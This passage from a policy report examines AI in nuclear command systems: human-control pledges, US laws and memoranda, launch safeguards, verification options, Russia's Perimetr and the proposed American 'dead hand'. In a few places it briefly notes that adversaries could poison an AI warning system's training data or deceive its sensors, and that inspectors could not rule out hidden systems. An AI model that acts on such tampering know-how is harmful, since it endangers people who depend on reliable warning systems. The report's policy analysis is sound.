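The declaration does not specify a date, format or level for the dialogue on nuclear risks. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in contact at working level, but Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the line on nuclear war "positive" but said "much more than rhetoric" was needed. The line comes from Ronald Reagan, who used it in 1984 and put it in a joint statement with the Soviet Union the next year.

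Still, the promised dialogue could be a suitable forum for discussing human control. China has consistently refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals, saying its own is much smaller, but a rule on human control would not require it to give up any warheads. Russia had argued a year earlier that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in discussions of AI in nuclear command. If it now declined to raise the subject with the other two largest nuclear powers, that would suggest it objected to more than the venue of Mexico's resolution.

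### The case for a binding rule

The existing pledges vary in scope, and governments can reword them at any time. The United States did so in 2023, when it dropped the nuclear clause from its proposed declaration on military AI. A treaty would give every member the same text, and any government that left would have to do so openly.

There are also technical reasons to limit AI's role in nuclear command. Mennesson and Harjani point out that developers have little data for training or testing such systems, so a model that performs well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and its operators might not notice until one of those threats appeared. Automation bias is another danger under pressure, because a machine's recommendation can seem more objective than a person's. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23,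 No. 4*, published by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, adds that AI systems can reach conclusions through steps nobody can inspect.

These are good reasons for caution, but a government could act on them without an international agreement. The main reason for a common rule is that each country's safety depends on the other side's system. If a Chinese or American warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, people in the other country may die. A government that believes its rival is automating to act faster may also feel pressure to do the same, and its own national policy does little to relieve that pressure unless the rival has one too.

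The narrowest treaty would ban machines from ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states could probably accept this without changing anything, since they say they already follow it. But, like the Biden–Xi statement, it would not cover AI that only informs the decision. A rule that covered such AI would do more to prevent a mistaken launch, but states do not agree on one.

UN talks on autonomous weapons offer little encouragement. In November 2026, the participating governments agreed only to keep talking. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

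### Objections and replies

Governments reveal very little about their nuclear command systems because an adversary that knows how one works may be able to disrupt it. Pakistan complained that Mexico's text overlooked differences in what states disclose. China made a related argument about another resolution in the same debate, that transparency should be voluntary and reflect differences in countries' security and the size of their nuclear forces.

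But the resolution asks states to publish only their policies. Any further reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". Britain, France and the United States have already published such policies without revealing how their systems work. Secrecy is a stronger objection to a binding treaty, because members would want evidence that others were complying, and a published policy provides little. Whether anyone could check compliance without exposing the systems is a separate question.

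Russia told the First Committee that states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and that any commitment would therefore be open to conflicting interpretations. India also said that states do not share an understanding of some of the concepts. They have a point, since even Mennesson and Harjani, who welcome the resolution, list the definition of human control and the meaning of oversight among the unanswered questions.

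States can discuss a rule before they agree on definitions, since they usually settle definitions by negotiating them. The resolution calls for work on "common understandings". A rule could also avoid the problem of defining AI by not mentioning it, as the three-power promise does. The term "human control" is harder to avoid, but negotiators could replace it with specific requirements. For example, they could require that a leader see the original warning data as well as a machine's summary, or that two officers be able to stop an automated message.

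A broad rule might prevent states from using AI that makes nuclear command safer. Software could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by spotting a faulty sensor sooner or sorting data so that officers have more time to think. India argued that AI could improve nuclear command, control and communications, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Australia voted for the resolution but also wanted it to cover the opportunities more fully.

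Mexico's text calls for human control of systems that "integrate" AI and does not ban AI from NC3. However, the only benefits of AI it mentions concern disarmament and related risk reduction, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. Adding a sentence on AI's benefits for warning and communications would have met the Western objection that Mennesson and Harjani report. But it seems unlikely that one missing sentence decided three votes. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

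A treaty could protect useful automation by limiting only what AI systems may do without human approval. This is difficult because a helpful tool can still weaken human control. For example, software that sorts warning data gives officers more time, but it also determines what they see first.

**Linkage to disarmament.** The resolution uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times. Nuclear-armed states could see a vote for the resolution as support for a disarmament agenda that they resist in other forums. The phrase can't be the Western three's only objection, since they told the committee that they share "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons", as France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025) records. They may object more to having states without nuclear weapons set the terms.

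One option is for the nuclear-armed states to negotiate the rule among themselves, as Russia would prefer. Many of the resolution's supporters would dislike that. Zimbabwe said its vote was not "a license" for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons, and Iran said that reducing risks cannot replace disarmament. They worry that rules for controlling the weapons safely make it easier to keep them. They would also lose their say, even though a nuclear war would harm countries without nuclear weapons too. But only the nine nuclear-armed governments can put a rule into effect, so a text that none of them supports will not change how any command system works.

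## How national rules apply the principle, and who can check

A promise of human control changes a nuclear command system only when a government turns the promise into instructions for the people who build and run the system. The United States has published more of these instructions than any other nuclear-armed state, but most are weaker than the promises it has made abroad. In June 2026, the Trump administration rescinded the instruction that came closest to matching those promises.

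### What Congress has enacted

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. The Verge reported that it would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control". Congress often limits the armed forces this way, since officials may not spend money on something it has forbidden. The ban was narrow, because its wording covered using such a system to launch a weapon but did not mention developing one.

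The bill never became law. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, also proposed a human-control amendment to the annual defence bill, which drew support from both parties, as Kasperowicz reported in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*. In 2024, the House approved a funding ban as Section 1627 of its defence bill for fiscal year 2025. But House and Senate negotiators agreed on a version with a milder clause, Section 1638, according to *Why Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL.

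Section 1638, now law, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity" of nuclear safeguards. The summary in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists what AI must leave intact: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that a message really comes from higher command, and the "positive human actions" needed for the president's decisions on nuclear use.

This is a statement of policy, not an enforceable prohibition. Its official title begins "Sense of Congress", a label for nonbinding opinions. It sets no penalty and withholds no money, so an administration that ignored it would face criticism but probably no legal consequences. Its main strength is that a president cannot cancel it by memorandum.

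The US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, apparently added nothing on human control of nuclear use. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, and the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers its main nuclear provisions, but neither overview mentions a clause on such control. Congress did extend its oversight of waivers under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, through a provision that AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* describes as an amendment on legal reviews.

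### The prohibition in the 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, when it voted 18 to 9 to approve its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted this prohibition.

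Much of the committee's language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their version says the secretary of defence "may not use" AI for the launch decision, "except as may be provided in another statute". The exception matters little, because Congress can always change its own laws. It is odder that the ban applies to the secretary, since the decision belongs to the president. In practice the ban would limit what the Pentagon could build for the president to use, but the senators did not say this explicitly.

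Like the Biden–Xi statement, the ban covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and advice that come before it. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Her own Senate bill (2026) would also have put any use of AI related to NC3 in a "high-consequence" category.

Other provisions of the Coons–Reed bill could matter more for the information a leader receives. Officials would have to review a system before development and again before use, test it under realistic conditions and keep a way to switch it off. But it is unclear whether these duties would apply to an early-warning system, because the bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons but exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

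After the committee vote, each chamber still had to pass its own version of the draft, and the two then had to negotiate a joint text for the president to sign, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 22 October 2026, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The ban could fail at the same stage as the House's funding ban did in 2024.

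### The instruction that Trump rescinded

President Biden had already issued a broader rule without Congress. In October 2024 he signed National Security Memorandum 25, and his administration published an accompanying framework that prohibited several uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The framework took this wording from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and made it an instruction to government agencies.

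A later president can withdraw such an instruction just as easily. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, which the privacy group EPIC links to the old memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

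The new memorandum's public text has no nuclear clause. It requires all AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person could meet that standard by correcting a system after it had acted, which falls short of keeping a human in the loop. The memorandum calls for a classified annex, which might contain a nuclear rule.

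There is little sign that the administration wanted to drop the nuclear rule in particular. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticizes the old memorandum for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates", and a month earlier the administration had repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop to the NPT conference. The promise still stands as a statement to other governments, but no public presidential instruction now applies it to AI.

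The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It binds the department, but it covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that only informs a commander. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the directive might cover some of the software used in nuclear planning.

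The directive's future is uncertain. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, had told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American and allied forces from any rapid update and asked what would offset those risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Small Wars Journal reported that another provision of the Senate draft, proposed by Senator Mark Kelly, would write the 2023 rules into law and effectively override the rewrite.

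### Safeguards older than AI

Long before AI became a concern, nuclear-armed states required human action through the two-person rule, authentication codes and electronic locks. Britain has been an exception to the use of electronic locks. Its submarine crews have long been able to fire without a code from London, which is one reason they could still carry out the orders in the prime minister's sealed letters if the government were destroyed.

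| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One officer or intruder completing a critical step alone | Two people acting together, or both obeying a genuine but mistaken order |
| Authentication codes | Crews acting on a forged or garbled order | A mistaken order from the real leader, or a forgery by someone with stolen codes |
| Electronic locks | A thief or rogue crew using a weapon without the code | Use of the weapon once higher command has released the code, for good or bad reasons |

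None of these safeguards checks the leader's information. Suppose that warning software mistakes a harmless event for an attack and the president believes it. The president reads out the right code, the command centre sends a genuine message, the crews compare it with their sealed cards, and enough of them turn their keys. Every safeguard has worked as intended, but the country has launched missiles in response to an attack that never happened. The closest thing to a check on the information is confirmation by a second kind of sensor, but a president does not have to wait for it.

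Section 1638 has the same gap, because it protects essentially these older safeguards. An AI system that filtered satellite data would not change the weapons, the message checks or the human steps. The law would be more relevant if software took over comparing the codes or replaced one of the two people.

AI could also weaken the two-person rule without removing either person. The rule works best when each person can judge independently. Two officers who read the same machine-written summary may both accept the same mistake, so the second officer adds much less protection than intended.

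### What Britain, France, China and Russia have published

None of these four governments appears to have published an instruction on AI in nuclear command as specific as the 2024 American framework. They have published more about who gives the order to use nuclear weapons than about what that person must know before giving it.

Britain comes closest on AI in general. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published a directive on "dependable" AI (JSP 936). It makes named senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI in their parts of the ministry. Britain's specific nuclear commitment is still the single sentence on "human political control" in the 2022 strategy, and it keeps most of its launch procedure secret.

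France has put more of its nuclear arrangements into law. Its defence code addresses the always/never problem through a system of "government control", meant to ensure that the president can always give the order and that the forces cannot act without one. Like the American safeguards, this system protects the link between the president and the weapons more than the information that reaches the president.

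China's defence white papers do not explain how the Central Military Commission would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or what role computers would play in that decision. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first might reduce the pressure to decide quickly, but other governments cannot learn from it how China would confirm that an attack had begun.

Russia's published nuclear deterrence policy, revised in November 2024, is unusual because it deals with information. It lists "reliable" data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use, but it does not specify what makes data reliable, who certifies them or whether a machine's assessment would be enough. If Russia defined "reliable", this condition could become a stronger public rule on the informing stage than any the United States now has in force.

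### How well a government can check itself

A foreign government can learn little from a briefing if the country giving it does not know whether its own forces follow the rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

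The principles come from a 2021 memo, which is not a formal instruction, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. The office that helps staff apply them was allowed to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. The sample was small, and the reported examples are tools for finding targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, so the findings may not apply to nuclear command, where rules are usually stricter. Still, the audit is a reason not to assume that engineers follow a principle because it has been published.

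Better records would make the rules easier to check. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and development teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. An auditor could compare these records with the software in service. The instruction covers AI that writes software, but not AI that advises a commander.

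The Senate committee's draft would add a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that AI systems work against a realistic enemy. But the Arms Control Association notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The Coons–Reed bill would make a review valid for three years and extend it to "substantially similar" variants. That could be a weakness for software that changes every few weeks, although the bill also calls for more testing when a system changes.

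American legislators and auditors can at least publish unwelcome findings about their own armed forces. China and Russia have no auditor as independent, so a foreign government would have to rely much more on what their leaders chose to disclose.

### What another government could verify

Arms control inspectors have usually counted physical objects. A missile silo is hard to hide from a satellite, and a team on site can count the warheads on a missile. Software is much harder to inspect because two programs can look the same from outside but behave differently, and an operator can swap one for the other after the inspectors leave. Human control also depends on the officers' training, their habits and the time they have to decide, none of which inspectors could learn from a copy of the program.

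Governments have less reason to cheat on human control than on the size of their arsenals. Few leaders want to hand their most important power to a machine, and a country is safer if its rival believes that a software error will not launch the country's missiles. A government might still automate more than it admitted, mainly if it feared losing the ability to retaliate. Because the incentive to cheat is weaker, modest measures might be worthwhile even though none could prove compliance.

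**Exchanges of doctrine** would be the easiest to arrange. Each government could describe which steps need a person's approval, which officers can stop a message, and whether the leader sees the original warning data, without disclosing codes, locations or sensor performance. The description might be false, and too much detail about who must approve what could help an enemy decide whom to attack first. But if a later exercise or statement contradicts the official text, the other side can ask about the specific discrepancy. A country's own officers can also learn from the text what their government has promised.

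**Shared definitions** would reveal even less. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states already published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, after work led by China. Defining human control would be harder. Americans disagree even on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Coons–Reed bill shows the difficulty. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, but defines them by how much harm a failure could do rather than by what the person must know or be able to do.

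A useful definition of human control would describe a task that someone could observe in an exercise. For instance, two governments might agree that an officer controls an attack assessment only if the officer can see the sensor data, has time to compare them with the machine's conclusion and can send a different conclusion to the leader. They could instead settle on vague words that let each side keep doing what it already does.

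**Briefings on testing** could show whether a government takes the problem seriously. Experts could explain how they test warning software with false signals, how often officers overrule it in exercises and what happens after an error. This information is more sensitive than doctrine because an enemy could use a list of the signals that fool a system to hide an attack or fake one. Governments could limit the danger by discussing methods but not results, or by testing a civilian system together on invented data. But they could still present only their successes, and a method that works on invented data may fail on real data.

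**Technical inspection** would provide the strongest evidence and carry the greatest risk. Inspectors with access to the real software might learn how to disable or deceive it, so no nuclear-armed state is likely to admit a rival's inspectors. A less intrusive method would use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved program and later check that the installed copy still matches. But someone they trust would have to examine the program first, and they would also have to trust the machine that calculates the hash. They could not rule out a second, hidden system. And for a large AI model, they could not predict its behavior in untested situations just by confirming that the file is unchanged.

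Inspecting hardware could be more practical at the launch stage. A government might show that a missile cannot fire unless two people turn physical switches that no computer can operate. Even this would expose part of a launch system's design, and inspectors would see only the sites they visited. Inspections would also confirm the part of human control that older safeguards already protect best. For the warning and advice that reach a leader, rival governments would probably accept no more than exchanges of doctrine and briefings on testing at present.

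## Where AI enters nuclear command systems

All nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, partly to make better and faster decisions, according to SIPRI (2025). It is much less clear how far they have brought it into nuclear command. Public evidence is firmer for AI in weapons research, aircraft maintenance and image processing than in the steps between a warning and a launch order. For those steps, the evidence is mostly contracts, research papers and statements of intent.

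Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. Her evidence is stronger for some entries, where she names a contract and a supplier, than for others, which she infers. For example, she thinks the B-2 bomber probably uses the same AI tools as the B-52 because the two aircraft need similar capabilities.

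US Strategic Command has said more about its plans for AI than about its current systems. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In March 2025 he told senators that the command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting it in nuclear systems. That wording suggests most adoption was still to come.

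His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, seems at least as keen on AI. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wanted AI to preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. None of these statements identifies a warning or launch system that already uses AI.

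### Seven tasks

AI could do at least seven jobs in or around NC3. The table describes how each would work, even if no country has adopted it.

| Task | What the system takes in | What it produces | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing sensor data | Infrared and radar signals | Tracks of moving objects | Warning analysts |
| Classifying a possible attack | Tracks, compared with past launches | A label such as "missile", with a confidence level | Duty teams at the warning centres |
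| Tracking mobile launchers | Satellite images, radar and intercepted signals | Estimated positions of missile vehicles | Officers who plan targets |
| Drafting assessments | Tracks, intelligence reports and messages | A written summary | Senior officers, then the leader |
| Generating response options | The assessment, war plans and the state of the forces | A list or ranking of options | The commander who briefs the leader |
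| Routing messages | An order and the condition of each link | A path for the message | Communications staff and launch crews |
| Defending networks | Network traffic and system logs | Alerts, or automatic blocking | Cyber defence staff |

Errors in sensor processing are hard to catch because every later step depends on the result. If software discards a faint heat signal as noise, the duty team never learns there was a signal. US officers look for agreement between satellite and radar data, but if software merges the two and officers see only the merged picture, a fault in the merging could look like agreement.

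Saalman reports that CASIC, a Chinese state-owned missile maker, had begun by 2015 to develop deep learning, a form of machine learning, to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. Both are research projects, and neither shows that China's nuclear warning system uses such software.

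A classifier that mistook a harmless event for a missile could set off the conference call that brings in the president, and one that missed a real missile would delay the call. In War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two Americans who favour automating nuclear retaliation, propose having several algorithms of different designs examine the infrared data, with a person stepping in unless they all agree. This would catch a mistake that only one algorithm made, but it would do less about a gap in the training data that they all shared.

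Russia and China carry some of their missiles on vehicles so that an enemy can't find them all. An AI system that tracks these mobile launchers would affect nuclear decisions by shaping war plans. If it mistook decoys for real launchers, planners might tell a leader that a first strike would destroy nearly all of an enemy's missiles when it would not. The public doesn't know how well any country can track mobile launchers.

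Language models are best suited to drafting assessments. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four trials of generative AI covering 15 uses, including command and control and decision support. Saalman notes that a Chinese military unit ordered a system for processing text in several languages. Neither the trials nor the system was specifically nuclear.

AI could help intelligence analysts connect related pieces of evidence. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba shortly before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, US commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this strong evidence that nuclear weapons were already there. Software might have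 made the connection in time, but a language model could also link two unrelated sightings in a plausible story.

Any mistake in the assessment carries over into the response options that software generates from it. The software can also make its own mistakes by leaving out a good option or underestimating the enemy's response. China's army has bought a machine-learning platform for decision-making and modelling, but a separate service runs the country's land-based nuclear missiles. In the United States, AI helps plan missions for the nuclear-capable B-52, according to Saalman, but planning a bomber's flight is a very different task from choosing a nuclear response.

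A routing error would usually delay or lose an order rather than create a false one, since launch crews check the codes. Losing an order to stop firing could still be disastrous. The US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists possible uses of AI in radio receivers, aircrew terminals and the president's voice conferences. Saalman cites a study which found that a Chinese nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. This saves time but leaves fewer officers to notice a misrouted message.

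AI used for network defence can disrupt the warning system it is meant to protect. If it wrongly blocks the link to a radar, the warning centre stops receiving the radar's data, which could look like the start of an attack. If it misses an intruder, the intruder may be able to feed false data into the first task on the list. In 2020 China's military reportedly ordered an AI platform from a company called EverSec to detect cyber threats. It is unclear whether the platform protects nuclear networks.

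### What each country is known to use

The United States has documented more uses of AI in its nuclear enterprise than China or India, but the clearest cases are outside nuclear command. The agency that maintains the warheads uses AI in modelling and simulation. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would have access to its models, partly for work on nuclear security. Drones photograph B-52s so that crews can find surface damage sooner. Mistakes in this work could make a weapon or aircraft less reliable, but they would not give a president a false warning.

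China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says the country is building up early warning, command and control, and "rapid response", but that passage does not mention AI. Saalman expects AI to help China's missile forces sort data and communicate faster, which is plausible but still an inference. Chinese scholars disagree about whether this would be good. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when governments distrust each other. A more recent Chinese article warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make people doubt its decisions in an emergency.

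Indian officials say very little about AI in nuclear command systems. A 2022 catalogue of military AI from India's defence ministry covers a wide range of uses but does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian diplomats have refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. India reportedly uses AI in making ballistic missiles. Its Rafale aircraft, some of which may have a nuclear role, have equipment that processes aerial images up to 100 times faster than before. Neither use involves deciding on or ordering a nuclear strike.

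It is unclear whether Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea uses modern AI in nuclear command. SIPRI notes that analysts still disagree about how far armed forces will adopt AI.

### How Perimetr works

Soviet designers built Perimetr (often spelled Perimeter), Russia's last-resort launch system, decades before modern AI, and it follows fixed rules.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes how the system reportedly worked. Once someone had switched it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, reportedly with seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors. If it detected any such signs, it checked for a working link to the General Staff's war room. If the link worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, since officials who could order retaliation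 were presumably still alive. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who could be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

The officers in the bunker could then launch command missiles, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders by radio to any surviving nuclear missiles. A human was therefore in the loop, but the officers would have had little information beyond the system's output and the silence of their communication lines, so their control may not have been meaningful.

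In a more alarming account, the American nuclear command expert Bruce Blair (1993) wrote that thousands of warheads could launch "automatically" if the top commanders were dead or out of action. He pointed to an exercise on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which cites the historian David Hoffman, says that the system "wasn't totally automatic". The two accounts may partly describe different stages. An officer might have had to release the command missiles, after which the nuclear missiles could respond to the radio signal without their own crews.

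The system's present condition is also uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a report in *Wired*, called the system "alleged". Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and working. His former post makes him well placed to know, but a Russian general also has reason to want Americans to believe the system works.

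Analysts also disagree about why the Soviet Union built Perimetr. It may have been meant to deter the United States from trying to kill the Soviet leadership. It could also have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

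The main concern in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) is that new Russian and Chinese weapons will leave a president too little time to respond. The paper cites an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could arrive six minutes after launch. Cruise missiles that radar can barely detect might destroy parts of the US command system before anyone gives an order.

They suggested that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the best-fitting response and direct the forces to carry it out. The proposal goes further than Perimetr, because the machine would assess the incoming attack itself and no officer would have to approve the launch.

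The argument for an automatic response is about deterrence. An enemy holds back if it believes it can't prevent retaliation. If it thinks its strike can land before the president decides how to respond, it might risk an attack. An automatic response would make that speed useless to the attacker.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could put missiles on roads and railways so that more would survive a first strike. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, leaving them equally short of time and perhaps more willing to negotiate. They said their main concern was that the country deal with the shrinking decision time, whichever option it chose. They also conceded that AI is "no panacea". A program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but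 developers cannot train one on repeated nuclear wars.

Their second War on the Rocks article, about five years later, added more detail. After an election, the president and advisers would work through possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the earlier choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy.

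O'Brien disputes the premise. He argues that over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more warning, even if its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines do threaten Washington, but they have for decades. He thinks Russia wants most of its new weapons so that it can get past American missile defences.

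O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with a real crisis. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors beforehand, and early fighting might destroy some of the sensors and communication links. A system directing nuclear forces would often have to guess, whereas in Go both players can see every piece on the board. He prefers simpler measures, such as more mobile command posts, sealed letters for submarine captains such as those Britain uses, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

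O'Brien's argument is stronger. Fast software does not help with a cruise missile that no sensor has detected. If sensors do detect an attack, the submarines already make retaliation likely, even if the president needs more time or dies. The proposal would also have its greatest effect in a tense crisis, when the president might switch the system to automatic and the data would be least reliable. Its most useful part is that presidents could rehearse these decisions in peacetime, which Lowther and McGiffin say they do not do now, and rehearsing does not need automation.

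There is some evidence that automated threats influence people. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. The researchers randomly varied only whether Russia's leaders controlled the launch or a system would launch automatically if it detected an intervention.

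Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The MPs did not, on average, find it more believable, but they were nine points more likely to favour backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates because nobody can reason with a computer.

The survey result supports the general idea that giving up control can strengthen a threat, but it is weaker support for an American dead hand. In the survey's scenario, Russia threatened to start a nuclear war over Estonia, which is hard to believe because Russia would suffer too. A U.S. threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States is already easier to believe. Respondents were also told that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to persuade its enemy that it was not bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves oppose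 automated launch because software can fail or be hacked. They recommend making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that governments have less reason to automate.

### Conventional AI that threatens nuclear forces

A country's AI can affect its rival's nuclear decisions without being part of either side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats to a country's ability to retaliate and AI in non-nuclear weapons among the main risks, alongside AI in NC3.

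In the 2018 Tsinghua report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that China and Russia fear American technology for finding mobile launchers because it could weaken their ability to retaliate. Even if the technology cannot find every launcher, a government that doubts that enough of its missiles would survive may feel pressure to fire them early or build more. Chen and Zhu listed possible defences, including deception, attacks on the enemy's sensors and techniques for fooling its AI, but warned that these could lead to misjudgement and accidental escalation.

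A 2024 paper from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman summarises, raises a similar concern about submarines. It says that AI, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could make them easier to find, and suggests mobile land-based missiles as a backup. If the paper is right about submarines, O'Brien's case for relying on them is weaker, though mobile missiles would still be a better answer than automatic launch.

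A conventional attack could also be mistaken for preparation for a nuclear one. Some radars, satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem known as entanglement. For example, an AI system might select a radar as a target because it guides air defences. If the same radar also warns of nuclear attack, the other side might conclude that the attacker is trying to disable its nuclear warning system. SIPRI lists a conventional strike that unintentionally compromises a nuclear deterrent as one possible cause of nuclear escalation.

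Uncrewed vehicles bring this danger closer to nuclear weapons. An AI-piloted American drone has flown in formation with the F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. India is developing underwater drones that could monitor foreign submarines, and Saalman warns that a collision could lead to escalation. A navy that lost a submarine might not know whether the collision was an accident.

The promises of human control offer little protection here. The United States applies "human control" to nuclear decisions but asks only for appropriate "human judgment" over conventional force, so the system that picked the radar would fall under the looser standard even if the strike had nuclear consequences. Under the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, a human could still approve the strike without knowing that the radar had a second purpose.

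### More time or a faster crisis

Cotton said that AI gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* reports. It could do so, for example, by giving leaders more time to think, since officers would spend less time sorting data.

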